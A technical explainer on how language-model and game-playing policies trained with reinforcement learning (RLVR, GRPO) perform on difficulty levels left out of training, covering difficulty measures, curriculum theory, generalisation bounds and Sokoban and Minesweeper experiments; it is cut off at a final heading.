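# How reward-trained policies perform on difficulty levels left out of training

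## What it means to test a policy on difficulty levels it was not trained on

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and an update to the system's parameters makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This training produces a policy, which is a rule that maps a situation to an action. In a driving simulator, the situation is the camera image and the action is a turn of the wheel. For a language model, they are a prompt and a stretch of text. Language models usually sample their words from a probability distribution, so the same policy can answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next.

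Training tasks cover only some range of difficulty. A researcher might train a policy on arithmetic puzzles with up to five numbers and test it on puzzles with six, or train it on hard contest problems and check how its score on easy ones changed. Such tests matter because many of the tasks people most want solved are harder than the ones they can currently reward, since a reward needs a task that someone can set and an answer that a person or program can check. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026), in *RLVE*, note that collecting many problems with known answers can be expensive. They hope that programs which check an answer without solving the problem will eventually allow training on tasks that people cannot easily solve.

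### Reward from automatic checks

Most of the recent evidence comes from language models trained with one kind of reward. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training in which a fixed program checks each answer. A correct answer earns a set amount, 10 in that work, and any other answer earns 0. *Tulu 3* used roughly 30,000 training prompts, consisting of school word problems from the GSM8K dataset, contest problems from the MATH dataset, and instructions with constraints that a program can test. The training maximises the expected reward minus a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the initial model.

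*Tulu 3* used an older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect and then credits an answer for beating the prediction. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) dropped the second network. Its algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of G answers to the same question and uses the group's own average as the yardstick. The advantage of answer i, which is the amount of credit or blame it gets, is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group standard deviation:

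$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Every token (word or piece of a word) in the answer gets the same advantage. The update then raises the probability of tokens in above-average answers and lowers it for the rest, with a limit on how far one update can move the probabilities. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question and scored them with a learned reward model rather than an automatic check. GRPO and RLVR are therefore separate choices, although a lot of later work combines them.

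*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses a checker that gives a reward of 1 if an answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. An answer's advantage then depends only on whether it is correct and on q, the fraction of correct answers in the group. *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) also describes this relationship. A correct answer gets √((1−q)/q) and a wrong one gets −√(q/(1−q)). If 2 answers out of 8 are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only 1 answer out of 64 is correct, that answer gets +7.94, so a rare correct answer is strongly reinforced. Changing the reward for a correct answer from 1 to 10 would leave these advantages the same, because the factor of 10 cancels.

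If all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Implementations avoid this by setting a small minimum for the standard deviation, as *OR Else* (2026) does, which makes every advantage in the group zero. A task that the policy always fails or always solves therefore adds no reward signal to the update. With groups of eight, a task that the policy solves 1% of the time produces both right and wrong answers in only about 8% of groups, while a task it solves 50% of the time does so in nearly every group. Difficulty thus affects what a policy can learn from a task, regardless of whether that learning transfers to other tasks.

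### Pass rate and pass@k

The pass rate of a model on a task is the share of its sampled attempts that are correct. If 32 attempts out of 128 succeed, the pass rate is 25%. It estimates p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. A related measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. For independent attempts on one task,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If a model has a p = 2% chance of solving a task on each try, its pass@1 is 2%, but its pass@32, the chance that at least one of 32 tries succeeds, is about 48%.

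The formula applies to one task at a time and gives badly wrong results when applied to the average of a whole benchmark. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning* (Parashar, Gui and colleagues, 2025) trained a small language model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct, with GRPO on MATH and tested it on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems. The model's pass@1 was 7.3% and its pass@32 was 33.3%. If every problem had a 7.3% chance of success per attempt, pass@32 would have been near 91%. The chances must be very uneven, with two thirds of the problems unsolved in 32 tries and a minority solved often. A low average score on a hard level can therefore mean slight competence on every task or good competence on a few.

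### Held-out items and held-out levels

Machine learning researchers usually test on held-out items, which are tasks absent from training. MATH has 7,500 training problems and 5,000 test problems, each with a difficulty level from 1 to 5. *Tulu 3* trained on all the training problems and tested on the test problems. Each test problem was new to the reward training, but the training had included many others at the same level.

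A held-out level is a stricter exclusion than a held-out item, because training uses no tasks from that level. Parashar and colleagues trained on levels 1 to 4 of MATH and kept level 5 for the test. A level-4 test problem is therefore a held-out item, and level 5 is a held-out level. A good score on held-out items is evidence that the policy did more than memorise answers. The held-out level tests whether the skill also extends to problems that need more steps than any in training, which a score on held-out items doesn't show.

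"Held-out" here means left out of the reward training under study. Similar tasks may well have appeared in the pretraining text of the base model (the model before reward training). Many papers instead write "out-of-distribution", a label that covers different kinds of test, and a policy could pass one kind and fail the others. Parashar and colleagues use it for a harder level of the same task. Zeng and colleagues use it for 50 kinds of problem that were absent from their training, and *DeepSeekMath* uses the near-synonym "out-of-domain" for every benchmark other than GSM8K and MATH.

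A held-out difficulty level can be below, between or above the trained levels. In the puzzle Countdown, the player combines given integers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target number. Suppose a policy trains on puzzles with three numbers and with five.

- Puzzles with two numbers are easier than anything in training. The test is whether skill on the longer puzzles includes the shorter ones, or whether training has damaged something the base model could do.
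- Puzzles with four numbers lie between trained levels. They require nothing longer than the policy has already met.
- Puzzles with six numbers are harder than everything in training, and success requires a longer chain of operations than any the reward ever reinforced.

Distance counts as well as direction. Six numbers is one step past five, and a good score there is weak evidence about twelve.

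### The train-by-test grid

Such tests fit naturally in a grid, with one row for each choice of training levels and one column for each test level. Parashar and colleagues' Countdown results for Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct give a small example. The figures are percentages of puzzles solved, and bold marks the training levels.

| Trained on | 2 numbers | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers | 6 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
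| No reward training (base model) | 16.0 | 5.6 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2, 3, 4 and 5 numbers | **96.1** | **64.9** | **28.8** | **18.1** | 9.2 |
| 5 numbers only | 0.0 | 43.9 | 16.4 | **18.1** | 6.5 |
| 6 numbers only | 3.1 | 23.1 | 18.1 | 11.3 | **5.3** |

Plain cells to the left of the bold ones are held-out levels easier than the training levels, and plain cells to the right are harder ones. No row has a held-out level between two training levels, as there would be if a policy were trained on three and five numbers and tested on four.

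The other rows should be compared with the base model's scores in the top row, because a low score can reflect either a gain or a loss from training. The policy trained only on five-number puzzles solved 6.5% of six-number puzzles, up from 0.1% for the base model. It also improved greatly on three-number puzzles, but it solved 0.0% of two-number puzzles, down from 16.0%.

In a clearer example from the same experiments, two models got nearly equal scores on held-out levels, but training had raised one score and lowered the other. After Qwen was trained on Countdown puzzles with two to five numbers, its score on six-number puzzles rose from 0.1% to 9.2%. After Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, another small model, was trained on MATH levels 1 to 4, its score on level 5 fell from 13.6% to 10.2%.

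The comparison has to stay within a cell because base scores differ so much between columns. Differences along a row mostly reflect how hard the columns are. Scores that fall from left to right don't by themselves show that training failed to carry over, since the base model's scores fall too. A single average baseline for the whole benchmark would make the easy columns look like successes and the hard ones like failures, regardless of the effect of training.

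Even with the right baseline, these comparisons need care. The "base model" in this grid had already gone through instruction tuning, so the differences measure only the effect of the last stage of training. Parashar and colleagues also gave partial reward for answers in the correct format, so some of a gain may come from writing answers in a form the checker can read rather than from better arithmetic. Every run used 12,800 training samples, so a run spread evenly over four levels included about a quarter as many five-number puzzles as the run trained only on those. Rows therefore differ in the amount of practice per level as well as in the choice of levels.

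### Four ways to rank difficulty

Everything so far has assumed that the levels are already in order. Researchers order them in at least four ways.

Human labels are the oldest measure of difficulty. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning* that the MATH levels follow a classification from the Art of Problem Solving community, a forum for contest mathematics. These labels stay fixed across experiments, and a reader knows roughly what "level 5" involves. However, they record difficulty for people rather than for models, and five levels are coarse for 12,500 problems.

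When a program generates the tasks, one of its settings can serve as the difficulty level. Generators provide unlimited new tasks and clear boundaries between levels. In Countdown, the level is the count of numbers. In Blocksworld, a planning puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, it is the length of the plan. Parashar and colleagues trained on Blocksworld plans of 1, 2, 4 and 6 steps and held out plans of 8. Zeng and colleagues built 400 generators of checkable problems, each with an integer difficulty setting. They required that solving an easier problem be either reducible to solving a harder one or part of solving it. For example, anyone who can sort any list of eleven numbers can sort any list of ten.

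The rule ranks problems by difficulty, but a policy may still do worse on problems ranked easier. In the Countdown grid, the policy trained on five numbers solved 43.9% of three-number puzzles and none with two. Llama's base scores in Blocksworld show a small reversal too, with 0.0% on two-step plans and 1.2% on four-step plans. Difficulty levels also have no common unit across settings. The step from five numbers to six in Countdown need not equal the step from six moves to eight in Blocksworld, so "one level beyond training" can describe very different increases in difficulty.

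A third approach measures how often one chosen model succeeds. Shi and colleagues ran Qwen 2.5 MATH 7B 128 times on each problem and set the difficulty to 100 × (1 − s/128), where s is the number of successes. If the model is very strong or very weak, it solves almost all or almost none of the problems, and most of them end up with the same score. Estimates from fewer attempts are less reliable. In Shi and colleagues' check, estimates from 64 attempts fell within 5 percentage points of the 128-attempt value more than 90% of the time, and estimates from 40 attempts did so about 80% of the time. Parashar and colleagues used 20 attempts for two datasets without human labels. With that number, the standard error can reach 11 percentage points, enough to put tasks near a border into the wrong group. Parashar and colleagues' paper describes the four groups both as quartiles of the error rates and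 as fixed bands (0–25% errors, 25–50% and so on), which produce different groups unless the error rates happen to be evenly spread.

The fourth method pools many models. Item response theory, which testing agencies developed for school and university examinations, estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together, from the full record of who answered what correctly. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each question one number and each test-taker one number:

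$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(\text{ability} - \text{difficulty}))}$$

The chance of a correct answer depends only on the model's ability minus the question's difficulty. A model of ability 1 has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 1. On a question of difficulty 3, the difference is −2 and the chance is 1/(1 + e²), or about 12%. On a question of difficulty −1, the chance is about 88%.

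Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, fitted the Rasch model to results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public collection of benchmark scores. They used six datasets, each with answers from between 4,354 and 5,870 language models. They sorted each dataset by estimated difficulty and divided it into ten bins of equal size, then fine-tuned models on one bin at a time. Versions with extra parameters for guessing, or for how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones, gave strange results; one placed questions that no model had answered correctly in the middle of the scale. Refitting the Rasch model on a random quarter of the language models barely changed the difficulty ranking, with rank correlations of at least 0.998.

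When every model has answered every question, the Rasch ranking of questions is the same as ranking them by the share of models that got them right. This share is a pass rate taken over models instead of over repeated attempts by one model. The ranking therefore describes a population of models, and a particular policy may have its own strengths and weaknesses.

### How far the measures agree

Human-style indicators of difficulty agree poorly with model-based difficulty. Kordi and colleagues compared several such indicators with their model-based measure by Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The highest correlations they report are 0.56, for answer length in MATH, and 0.49, for the number of reasoning steps in GSM8K. For the number of reasoning steps in MATH, the correlation is −0.08. The number of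 steps therefore predicts moderately well which school word problems are hard for language models, but it has almost no predictive value for contest problems.

Kordi and colleagues followed the leaderboard in using only level-5 MATH problems, so their results cannot be used to test the labels from 1 to 5, and correlations tend to shrink when all the items come from one end of a scale. The 0.56 also conflicts with a caption in the paper's appendix, which describes the correlation between answer length and difficulty as consistently negative. The overall picture doesn't depend on that number, since most of the other correlations are weak, and the one for answer length in MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, is −0.28.

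A question's grade level does not always match how hard it is for language models. For example, a third-grade science question about what happens when a force pushes a rolling ball in the direction it is already moving is in the hardest tenth of its dataset for language models. An eighth-grade question about the drawbacks of river dams is in the easiest tenth.

Shi and colleagues report seemingly contrary evidence. Their model's average solve rate falls from 86.0% at MATH level 1 to 52.7% at level 5, and they conclude that the labels and pass rates agree well. But across individual problems, the Pearson correlation (computed on the values, not their ranks) is only −0.34, so the label accounts for about 12% of the variation in solve rate. The labels separate large groups of problems on average but are weak predictors of the solve rate on any one problem. This complicates held-out-level experiments,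 because a level defined by human labels will contain many tasks that are no harder for the model than the ones it trained on.

"Very hard" has no meaning without a named measure of difficulty. Level 5 is the highest human-assigned level in MATH, and Qwen 2.5 MATH 7B solves more than half of the problems at that level. Kordi and colleagues divided only the level-5 problems into ten bins from easiest to hardest, so even their easiest MATH bin contains problems at the highest human level. Before training, Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct solved 0.1% of six-number Countdown problems, though six numbers looks like a modest setting. Two experiments can both fit the description "training on easy, testing on hard" and share neither the easy tasks nor the hard ones.

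Levels based on pass rate also change during training. Zeng and colleagues show this for list sorting: as the policy trains, some problems that were too hard come within its reach, while others that were suitably challenging become too easy. In the Countdown grid, the base model failed 94% of three-number puzzles, which would roughly place them, as a class, in the hardest of Parashar and colleagues' four fixed bands. After training on two to five numbers, the policy failed 35% of three-number puzzles, which would place them in the second-easiest band. A pass-rate level is therefore well defined only for a particular model at a particular point in its training. Rasch difficulties stay stable for longer because they are based on thousands of models, but Kordi and colleagues caution that they too could change as language models' abilities change.

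## Theory: why reward training might or might not carry over to other difficulty levels

Suppose a task has n steps, one wrong step ruins the answer, and the policy gets each step right independently with probability p. The policy then solves the task with probability pⁿ. Harder levels have more steps, but every step uses the same skill, so anything that raises p helps at every level. Transfer between levels is complete in this model, so we can use it to predict how test scores would look if transfer were complete.

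Let reward training on short tasks raise p from 0.80 to 0.95.

| Steps in the task | Success at p = 0.80 | Success at p = 0.95 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| 16 | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| 40 | 0.0001 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.0000000002 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

If training raises a policy's chance of getting each step right from 80% to 95%, and steps succeed or fail independently, its chance of getting every step right rises by about 40 percentage points on four-step problems, 13 on forty-step problems and roughly half a point on hundred-step problems. The gain is largest, at about 50 points, on problems with eight or nine steps. After this training, a test with one attempt at each of 200 hundred-step problems would still record no successes about 30% of the time. A small gain on a very hard level, or even no gain, therefore does not by itself prove that nothing transferred.

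Real tasks depart from this model in ways that both raise and lower scores. Harder tasks may need a new skill. If one step in a 16-step task needs a skill that the policy applies correctly only 1% of the time, success falls from 44% to about 0.5%, and it could not exceed 1% even if the other 15 steps were perfect. Errors may also be correlated within tasks. A policy that never errs on half the tasks and gets 90% of steps right on the other half has the same average p of 0.95, but it solves about 51% of 40-step tasks instead of 13%. Self-correction also raises scores. A policy that notices and repairs half its mistakes behaves as if p were 0.975 and solves 36% of 40-step tasks.

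The model fits search tasks worst, because the number of possible paths grows with the size of the puzzle. If a Countdown puzzle with n numbers takes n − 1 operations, the grid scores for the policy trained on two to five numbers correspond to a per-operation accuracy p of 96% on two-number puzzles and only 62% on six-number puzzles, so no single p fits both.

### Why very hard tasks give little training signal

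GRPO learns from a task only when the group of sampled answers contains both right and wrong ones. Let p now stand for the chance that a whole attempt succeeds. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Knapsack RL*, subtract the two useless outcomes, all right and all wrong, to get the probability that a group of G answers is informative:

$$P(\text{informative}) = 1 - (1-p)^G - p^G$$

With G = 8, the probability of an informative group is about 0.08 at p = 0.01, 0.99 at p = 0.5 and 0.008 at p = 0.001. Seeing both outcomes takes 1/p + 1/(1−p) − 1 attempts on average, which is 3 at p = 0.5 and 100 at p = 0.01. At p = 0.01, a trainer would need 229 attempts in a group for a 90% chance that it is informative.

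A mixed group, with both successes and failures, need not give a weak signal even when successes are few. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves that, apart from the penalty for moving away from the initial model, the gradient has an upper bound proportional to the standard deviation of the group's rewards. One success in eight already gives 66% of the largest possible standard deviation. This is only an upper limit on the update, but it suggests that the main problem on hard tasks is that mixed groups are rare.

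The shortage can be severe. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with eight answers per problem, and the share of problems with only wrong answers peaked near 95% during the first 70 updates and was still around 20% late in training. They address this by moving attempts from easy problems to hard ones, with as many as 93 attempts on a single problem. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) illustrates the same idea with an example in which the easier of two problems gets 4 attempts and the harder gets 12, instead of 8 each.

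Training on shorter tasks could also make long tasks learnable before the policy has solved one, by raising the success rate per step. In the pⁿ model, a group of eight attempts at a forty-step task is informative about 0.1% of the time when each step succeeds with probability 0.80, and 67% of the time when that probability is 0.95. The higher rate of informative groups helps only if the long tasks are in the training set. A held-out level contributes no groups, so its score can change only through parameters that the trained levels also use.

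### The implicit curriculum

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea into a theory of training on mixed difficulty levels. The task is to track a state through a list of L instructions. For example, a problem could start with five cups in a row, give L instructions for rearranging them and ask for the final order. Difficulty depends only on L. The theory assumes that following the instructions in the wrong order, or repeating some, almost never leads to the right final state, so a correct answer is good evidence of a correct procedure.

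The policy is a very small transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. Its attention layer selects an instruction to read, and a second layer applies that instruction to the current state. Huang and colleagues assume that the second layer already applies single instructions almost perfectly, and freeze it. Training has to teach the attention layer which instruction belongs to which step. At the start, attention is spread evenly over the whole list. The reward is 1 for the right final state and 0 otherwise. Training uses REINFORCE, an older and simpler method than PPO or GRPO.

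The central lemma gives the expected reward J and the training gradient at length L:

$$J_L \approx \frac{1}{d} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{d}\right)\Delta^L, \qquad \text{gradient} \propto \Delta^L (1 - \Delta)$$

Here d is the number of possible states, and 1/d is the chance of guessing correctly. Δ is the probability of the correct next state minus the probability of an unrelated wrong one. Apart from the guessing term, this formula is the pⁿ model, derived from how a network works. The gradient is tiny when the policy almost never completes a task, because Δ^L is tiny. It also shrinks as the policy masters the task, because 1 − Δ approaches zero.

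If Δ rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the gradient on four-step tasks halves, while the gradient on forty-step tasks grows about 240-fold. In the full theory, Δ also depends on length, because more instructions compete for attention in a longer list. Long tasks therefore become useful later than this calculation implies.

When a network is trained only on tasks beyond a critical length, its reward stays at the guessing rate, and the initial gradient shrinks exponentially with task length L. Supervised training, which corrects every step, succeeds at lengths beyond that point, so the network can represent the solution, but a reward for the final answer gives too little guidance to find it.

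Huang and colleagues next train on an equal mix of lengths, each R times the one before. When R is a moderate constant, the next length begins to give a useful gradient while the model is still improving on the previous one. The gradients from both lengths move the same attention parameters in the same direction, and the model steadily learns longer lengths. They call this an implicit curriculum because no one has to schedule the levels.

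A large R leaves gaps in the range of difficulty. Attention must then become nearly perfect on the shorter tasks before the next length gives any useful signal, and by then the gradient from the shorter tasks has almost vanished. Reward on the next length stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly. In this theory, the policy still masters the longest tasks eventually, but it takes longer by a factor that grows as a power of d.

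These theorems consider only lengths included in training. The model uses the same attention parameters for all lengths, which is a reason to expect gains on an omitted length between two trained ones, but the theorems do not prove this. They do imply that leaving out middle levels can delay learning on a hard level included in training.

Huang and colleagues tested the theory on multiplication of two N-digit numbers, using GRPO and two Qwen language models. When the training mix had small gaps between lengths, accuracy on the longer multiplications began to improve, one length after another. With large gaps, accuracy on the longest trained length stayed at zero for all 1,000 updates. This is consistent with a long plateau, but the run was too short to rule out permanent failure. For the larger model, the mix with large gaps also had a harder top level (18 digits instead of 10), so gap size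 was not the only difference.

Runs that train on a single length give more direct evidence about held-out levels. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct passed 90% accuracy within 100 updates when trained on three or four digits alone, and it also improved on neighbouring lengths, but its accuracy stayed at zero when it trained on five digits alone. The larger Qwen3-4B-Base learned from four, five or six digits alone. It also improved on lengths down to three digits and up to nine, beyond which accuracy dropped sharply.

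Accuracy can drop sharply even when the underlying skill transfers completely. Schoolbook multiplication of two N-digit numbers needs N² single-digit products, so under the pⁿ model, 90% accuracy at four digits would become 59% at nine digits and 12% at eighteen. Outside arithmetic, hard problems may differ from easy ones in more than length. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that hard problems may require rarer skills or involve unfamiliar subject matter, and that the theory leaves out planning and search.

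### A theorem that reaches untrained levels

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves a result that extends to difficulty levels absent from training. Each prompt lists the links of two separate chains, each n points long, and gives a starting point. The policy must name the end of the chain that contains that point. It can write intermediate points before answering, but only the final answer earns reward. Difficulty is the number of links between the starting point and the end.

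If a fixed share of the training tasks start within a few links of the end of the chain and any others start far away, a simplified one-layer transformer learns, in time polynomial in n, to move to the correct next point with probability at least 1 − ε. This holds for every starting distance, including those left out of training. If every training task instead starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain's length from the end, the policy hardly changes for a time exponential in n.

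Transfer works here because the setup treats all points alike. The policy's behaviour depends only on how often it moves forward, moves backward or switches chains, so the forward step it learns on short tasks is the same one it needs on long tasks. The theorem also assumes that the policy starts with some preference for moving forward.

The guarantee applies to single steps, so errors still compound. The chance of forty correct steps in a row could be as low as 13% with ε = 0.05, but is at least 96% with ε = 0.001. Training and test tasks also have the same chain length n, so the theorem covers more distant starting points but not larger graphs.

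Ran-Milo and colleagues ran experiments that partly support the result. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on systems of arithmetic equations and tested it on problems of complexity 15, where complexity reflects how much reasoning the answer takes.

| Training problems | Accuracy at complexity 15 |
|---|---|
| Complexity 15 only | 52.9% |
| Complexity 1 to 10 | 91.6% |
| Complexity 1 to 15 | 96.2% |

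Leaving out the top five levels lowered the score by less than 5 points, while leaving out everything easier than the test level lowered it by 43. A separate comparison held the number of levels, the share of the hardest problems and the training budget fixed, and including simple problems still helped. The theorem allows a training set of only simple tasks, but in the language-model experiments, training on very simple problems alone did not generalise to the hardest ones. Intermediate difficulty matters in practice in some way that the theorem does not capture.

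### The performance bound for an easy-to-hard curriculum

Parashar and colleagues take a different approach, with a theorem about a policy that trains on K levels in order and ends at the target level K. The theorem uses value functions. Q(s, a) is the total reward a policy can expect if it adds the token a to the text s, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ below 1. Q*ₖ is the value function of the best possible policy at level k. The theorem limits the gap between the best policy's values and the learned policy's values at the target level:

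$$\text{gap} \le \sum_{k=1}^{K}(A_k + B_k + S) + \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} D_k$$

- Aₖ = γ^T ηₖ is the error that remains after T policy updates at level k. It shrinks as T grows. The derivation uses ηₖ for the error both before and after training on the level, but the term makes sense only if ηₖ is the starting error.
- Bₖ = 2γ(1 − γ^T)δₖ/(1 − γ)² comes from errors in estimating the current policy's values. At γ = 0.9 and large T, the multiplier is 180, so an estimation error δₖ of 0.01 adds 1.8 to the bound. If the total reward can never exceed 1, the bound is then uninformative.
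- S = 2γ/(β(1 − γ)²) comes from the size of the policy updates, and a larger step-size parameter β reduces it.
- Dₖ is the distance between the best value function at an earlier level k and the best one at the target, averaged over the situations that arise at the target level. It is large when good behaviour on easy tasks is a poor guide to good behaviour on the target.

Adding an easy level can only raise the bound, because the first sum already includes the error from training on the target itself and the distances in the last sum can't be negative. The bound is therefore lowest for training on the target alone. Parashar and colleagues take the last sum as a reason to choose levels that approach the target smoothly, but the theorem does not show that easy levels help. Under its assumptions, it only limits how badly a curriculum can do.

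The distance term can also miss differences in difficulty. If one checker marks every level and the levels differ only in which prompts appear, the best value function is the same at all levels and every distance is zero. Six-number Countdown puzzles are still harder to learn than two-number puzzles, so the difference must appear elsewhere. It can appear in δₖ, a worst-case error over all texts, including prompts from levels the policy has not yet reached. Assuming that δₖ is small therefore means assuming much of what a theorem about transfer would need to prove.

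According to a second theorem, a curriculum can need fewer training samples than direct training. The theorem assumes that direct training needs m times as many samples as the curriculum's last stage, with m greater than 1. The worked example uses three levels and m = 1.8. Evidence that m is this large has to come from experiments, such as those Parashar and colleagues ran alongside the theory.

Neither theorem covers a level left out of training, because in both, the target is one of the K trained levels. If the target received no updates, T would be zero there and γ^T would be 1, so the starting error would remain in the bound at full size and the bound would not guarantee any improvement.

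### Why generalisation bounds stop at the training distribution

Statistical learning theory offers another kind of guarantee. A policy's average reward on training tasks drawn at random from a distribution should be close to its average over the whole distribution, unless the policy was flexible enough to fit the sample by accident. PAC-Bayes bounds measure this flexibility against a preference fixed in advance, such as one for models with short descriptions.

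Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derive such a bound for RLVR. Let C be the number of bits needed to describe the change that training made to the model, m the number of training tasks and G the number of sampled answers per task. For a reward of 0 or 1, the following holds with probability at least 1 − α:

$$R \ge \hat{R} - \left(1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{G}}\right)\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + 2\ln C + \ln(2/\alpha)}{2m}}$$

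R is the average reward over the whole training distribution, and R̂ is the average measured on the training tasks. Zhu and colleagues' mathematics dataset has 456,285 questions. With 64 answers per question and α = 0.05, the penalty is about 7 percentage points for a change that compresses to 5,000 bits. A change of 10 million bits would raise the penalty above 100 points, making the guarantee meaningless.

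To keep C small, Zhu and colleagues train a teacher model with few restrictions, then train a student to match it while adjusting very few parameters, which they store at low precision. On mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy exceeds the base model's by 9–51% and is within 6–11% of the student's measured accuracy. This is good evidence that the gains extend to held-out items.

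The guarantee does not cover held-out levels, because its proof requires the training tasks to be drawn independently from the distribution that the guarantee describes. Suppose training uses only levels 1 to 4, and two policies behave identically on those levels, but one solves all of level 5 and the other solves none of it. Both have the same measured reward, and if their descriptions are equally long, both get the same guarantee.

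A policy can meet a bound on average accuracy even if it fails every task at a level that training included. Suppose 90% of the training distribution is easy and 10% is hard, and the bound guarantees 80% accuracy overall. A policy that solves 89% of the easy tasks and none of the hard ones satisfies that guarantee. The guarantee does not apply to a test of only hard tasks, because that test uses a different distribution.

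Zhu and colleagues state this limit and provide a separate theorem for a new distribution. It requires a sample of tasks from that distribution, a way to check the answers, and a policy chosen without using the sample. The penalty then no longer depends on the description length C. With 1,000 new tasks, 64 answers to each and α = 0.05, it is about 5 points. The theorem gives an error margin for a measured test score, so it can't predict performance on an untested level.

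## Experiments with policies that act in games and simulators

Games gave researchers an early way to test policies on tasks outside their training, because a program can generate as many stages as an experiment needs. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues trained policies on fixed sets of stages from CoinRun, a platform game in which the policy runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. Tests on new stages showed overfitting even with thousands of training stages. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues extended the design to 16 games with Procgen, introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2020). The new stages in these tests come from the same generator with the same settings, so they are held-out items rather than held-out difficulty levels. Procgen has an easy and a hard mode, but its standard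 protocol trains and tests within one mode.

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) came closer to testing a held-out difficulty level. It used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so some mistakes can't be undone. Its puzzle collection, Boxoban, has unfiltered, medium and hard sets. A recurrent network trained mainly on unfiltered puzzles solved nearly all new puzzles of that kind and a smaller share of the harder ones. Extra computation before moving raised its success rate, a result that Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) replicated in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. However, an unfiltered set can contain some very hard puzzles, so Boxoban tests a policy on puzzles that were rare in training, which is a milder test than leaving out a whole difficulty level.

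### More boxes and more mines

In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained the language model Qwen3-4B to play games through text on six-by-six boards. They trained it on Sokoban with two boxes and, separately, on Minesweeper with three mines, then tested the policies on boards with more boxes or more mines.

The experiment compares ordinary reinforcement learning, where every attempt at a board is independent, with meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL), where the model gets up to three attempts at the same board. After a failure, the meta-RL model writes a note on what went wrong and starts the board again with its earlier attempts and notes in the prompt. A move in the first attempt also earns credit for success in later ones, discounted by a factor of 0.6 per attempt. Training can therefore reinforce a failed attempt that uncovers useful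 information. Both methods use up to 24 attempts per board for each update.

At the training settings, these were the percentages of boards solved within three attempts:

| Policy | Sokoban, 2 boxes | Minesweeper, 3 mines |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 12.9 | 8.6 |
| Best ordinary RL | 44.1 | 55.1 |
| Meta-RL | 55.9 | 74.4 |

Both trained policies did worse as the number of boxes in Sokoban or mines in Minesweeper grew. The meta-RL policy stayed ahead throughout, by about 10 percentage points at the hardest Sokoban setting and 5 at the hardest Minesweeper setting. These leads were presumably measured over more than one attempt per board, since the meta-RL policy was behind on first attempts with three mines, at 44.1% against 52.0%.

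Jiang and colleagues conclude that meta-RL generalises better to harder tasks. It does score higher on them, but it already led by 12 points in Sokoban and 19 in Minesweeper at the training settings. On the harder boards, its lead hardly changed in Sokoban and shrank by about three quarters in Minesweeper. These gaps don't show that meta-RL keeps a larger share of its skill when the boards get harder. The smaller Minesweeper lead isn't good evidence that it keeps a smaller share either, because a gap in percentage points tends to shrink when both scores approach zero. The comparison also lacks the base model's scores on the harder boards.

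Adding a box to a Sokoban puzzle means the solution needs more pushes and makes success by luck rarer. The boxes can also block one another, so the policy has to plan the order in which it moves them. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience*, found that training helped much less with the extra box. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's success from 13% to 37% on puzzles with one box, but only from 2% to 6% on puzzles with two. This fits the theory that a policy learns little from tasks it almost never solves.

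More mines make Minesweeper harder, even though the player wins by opening every safe cell and has fewer of them to open. A cell with no neighbouring mines opens the cells around it automatically, and extra mines leave fewer such cells, so the player has to make more of the choices individually. The numbers on opened cells may also not show which remaining cells are safe, and then even a perfect player must guess. Part of the decline in performance with more mines could therefore be unavoidable. A comparison with the best possible player would show how large that part is.

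### Deeper scrambles

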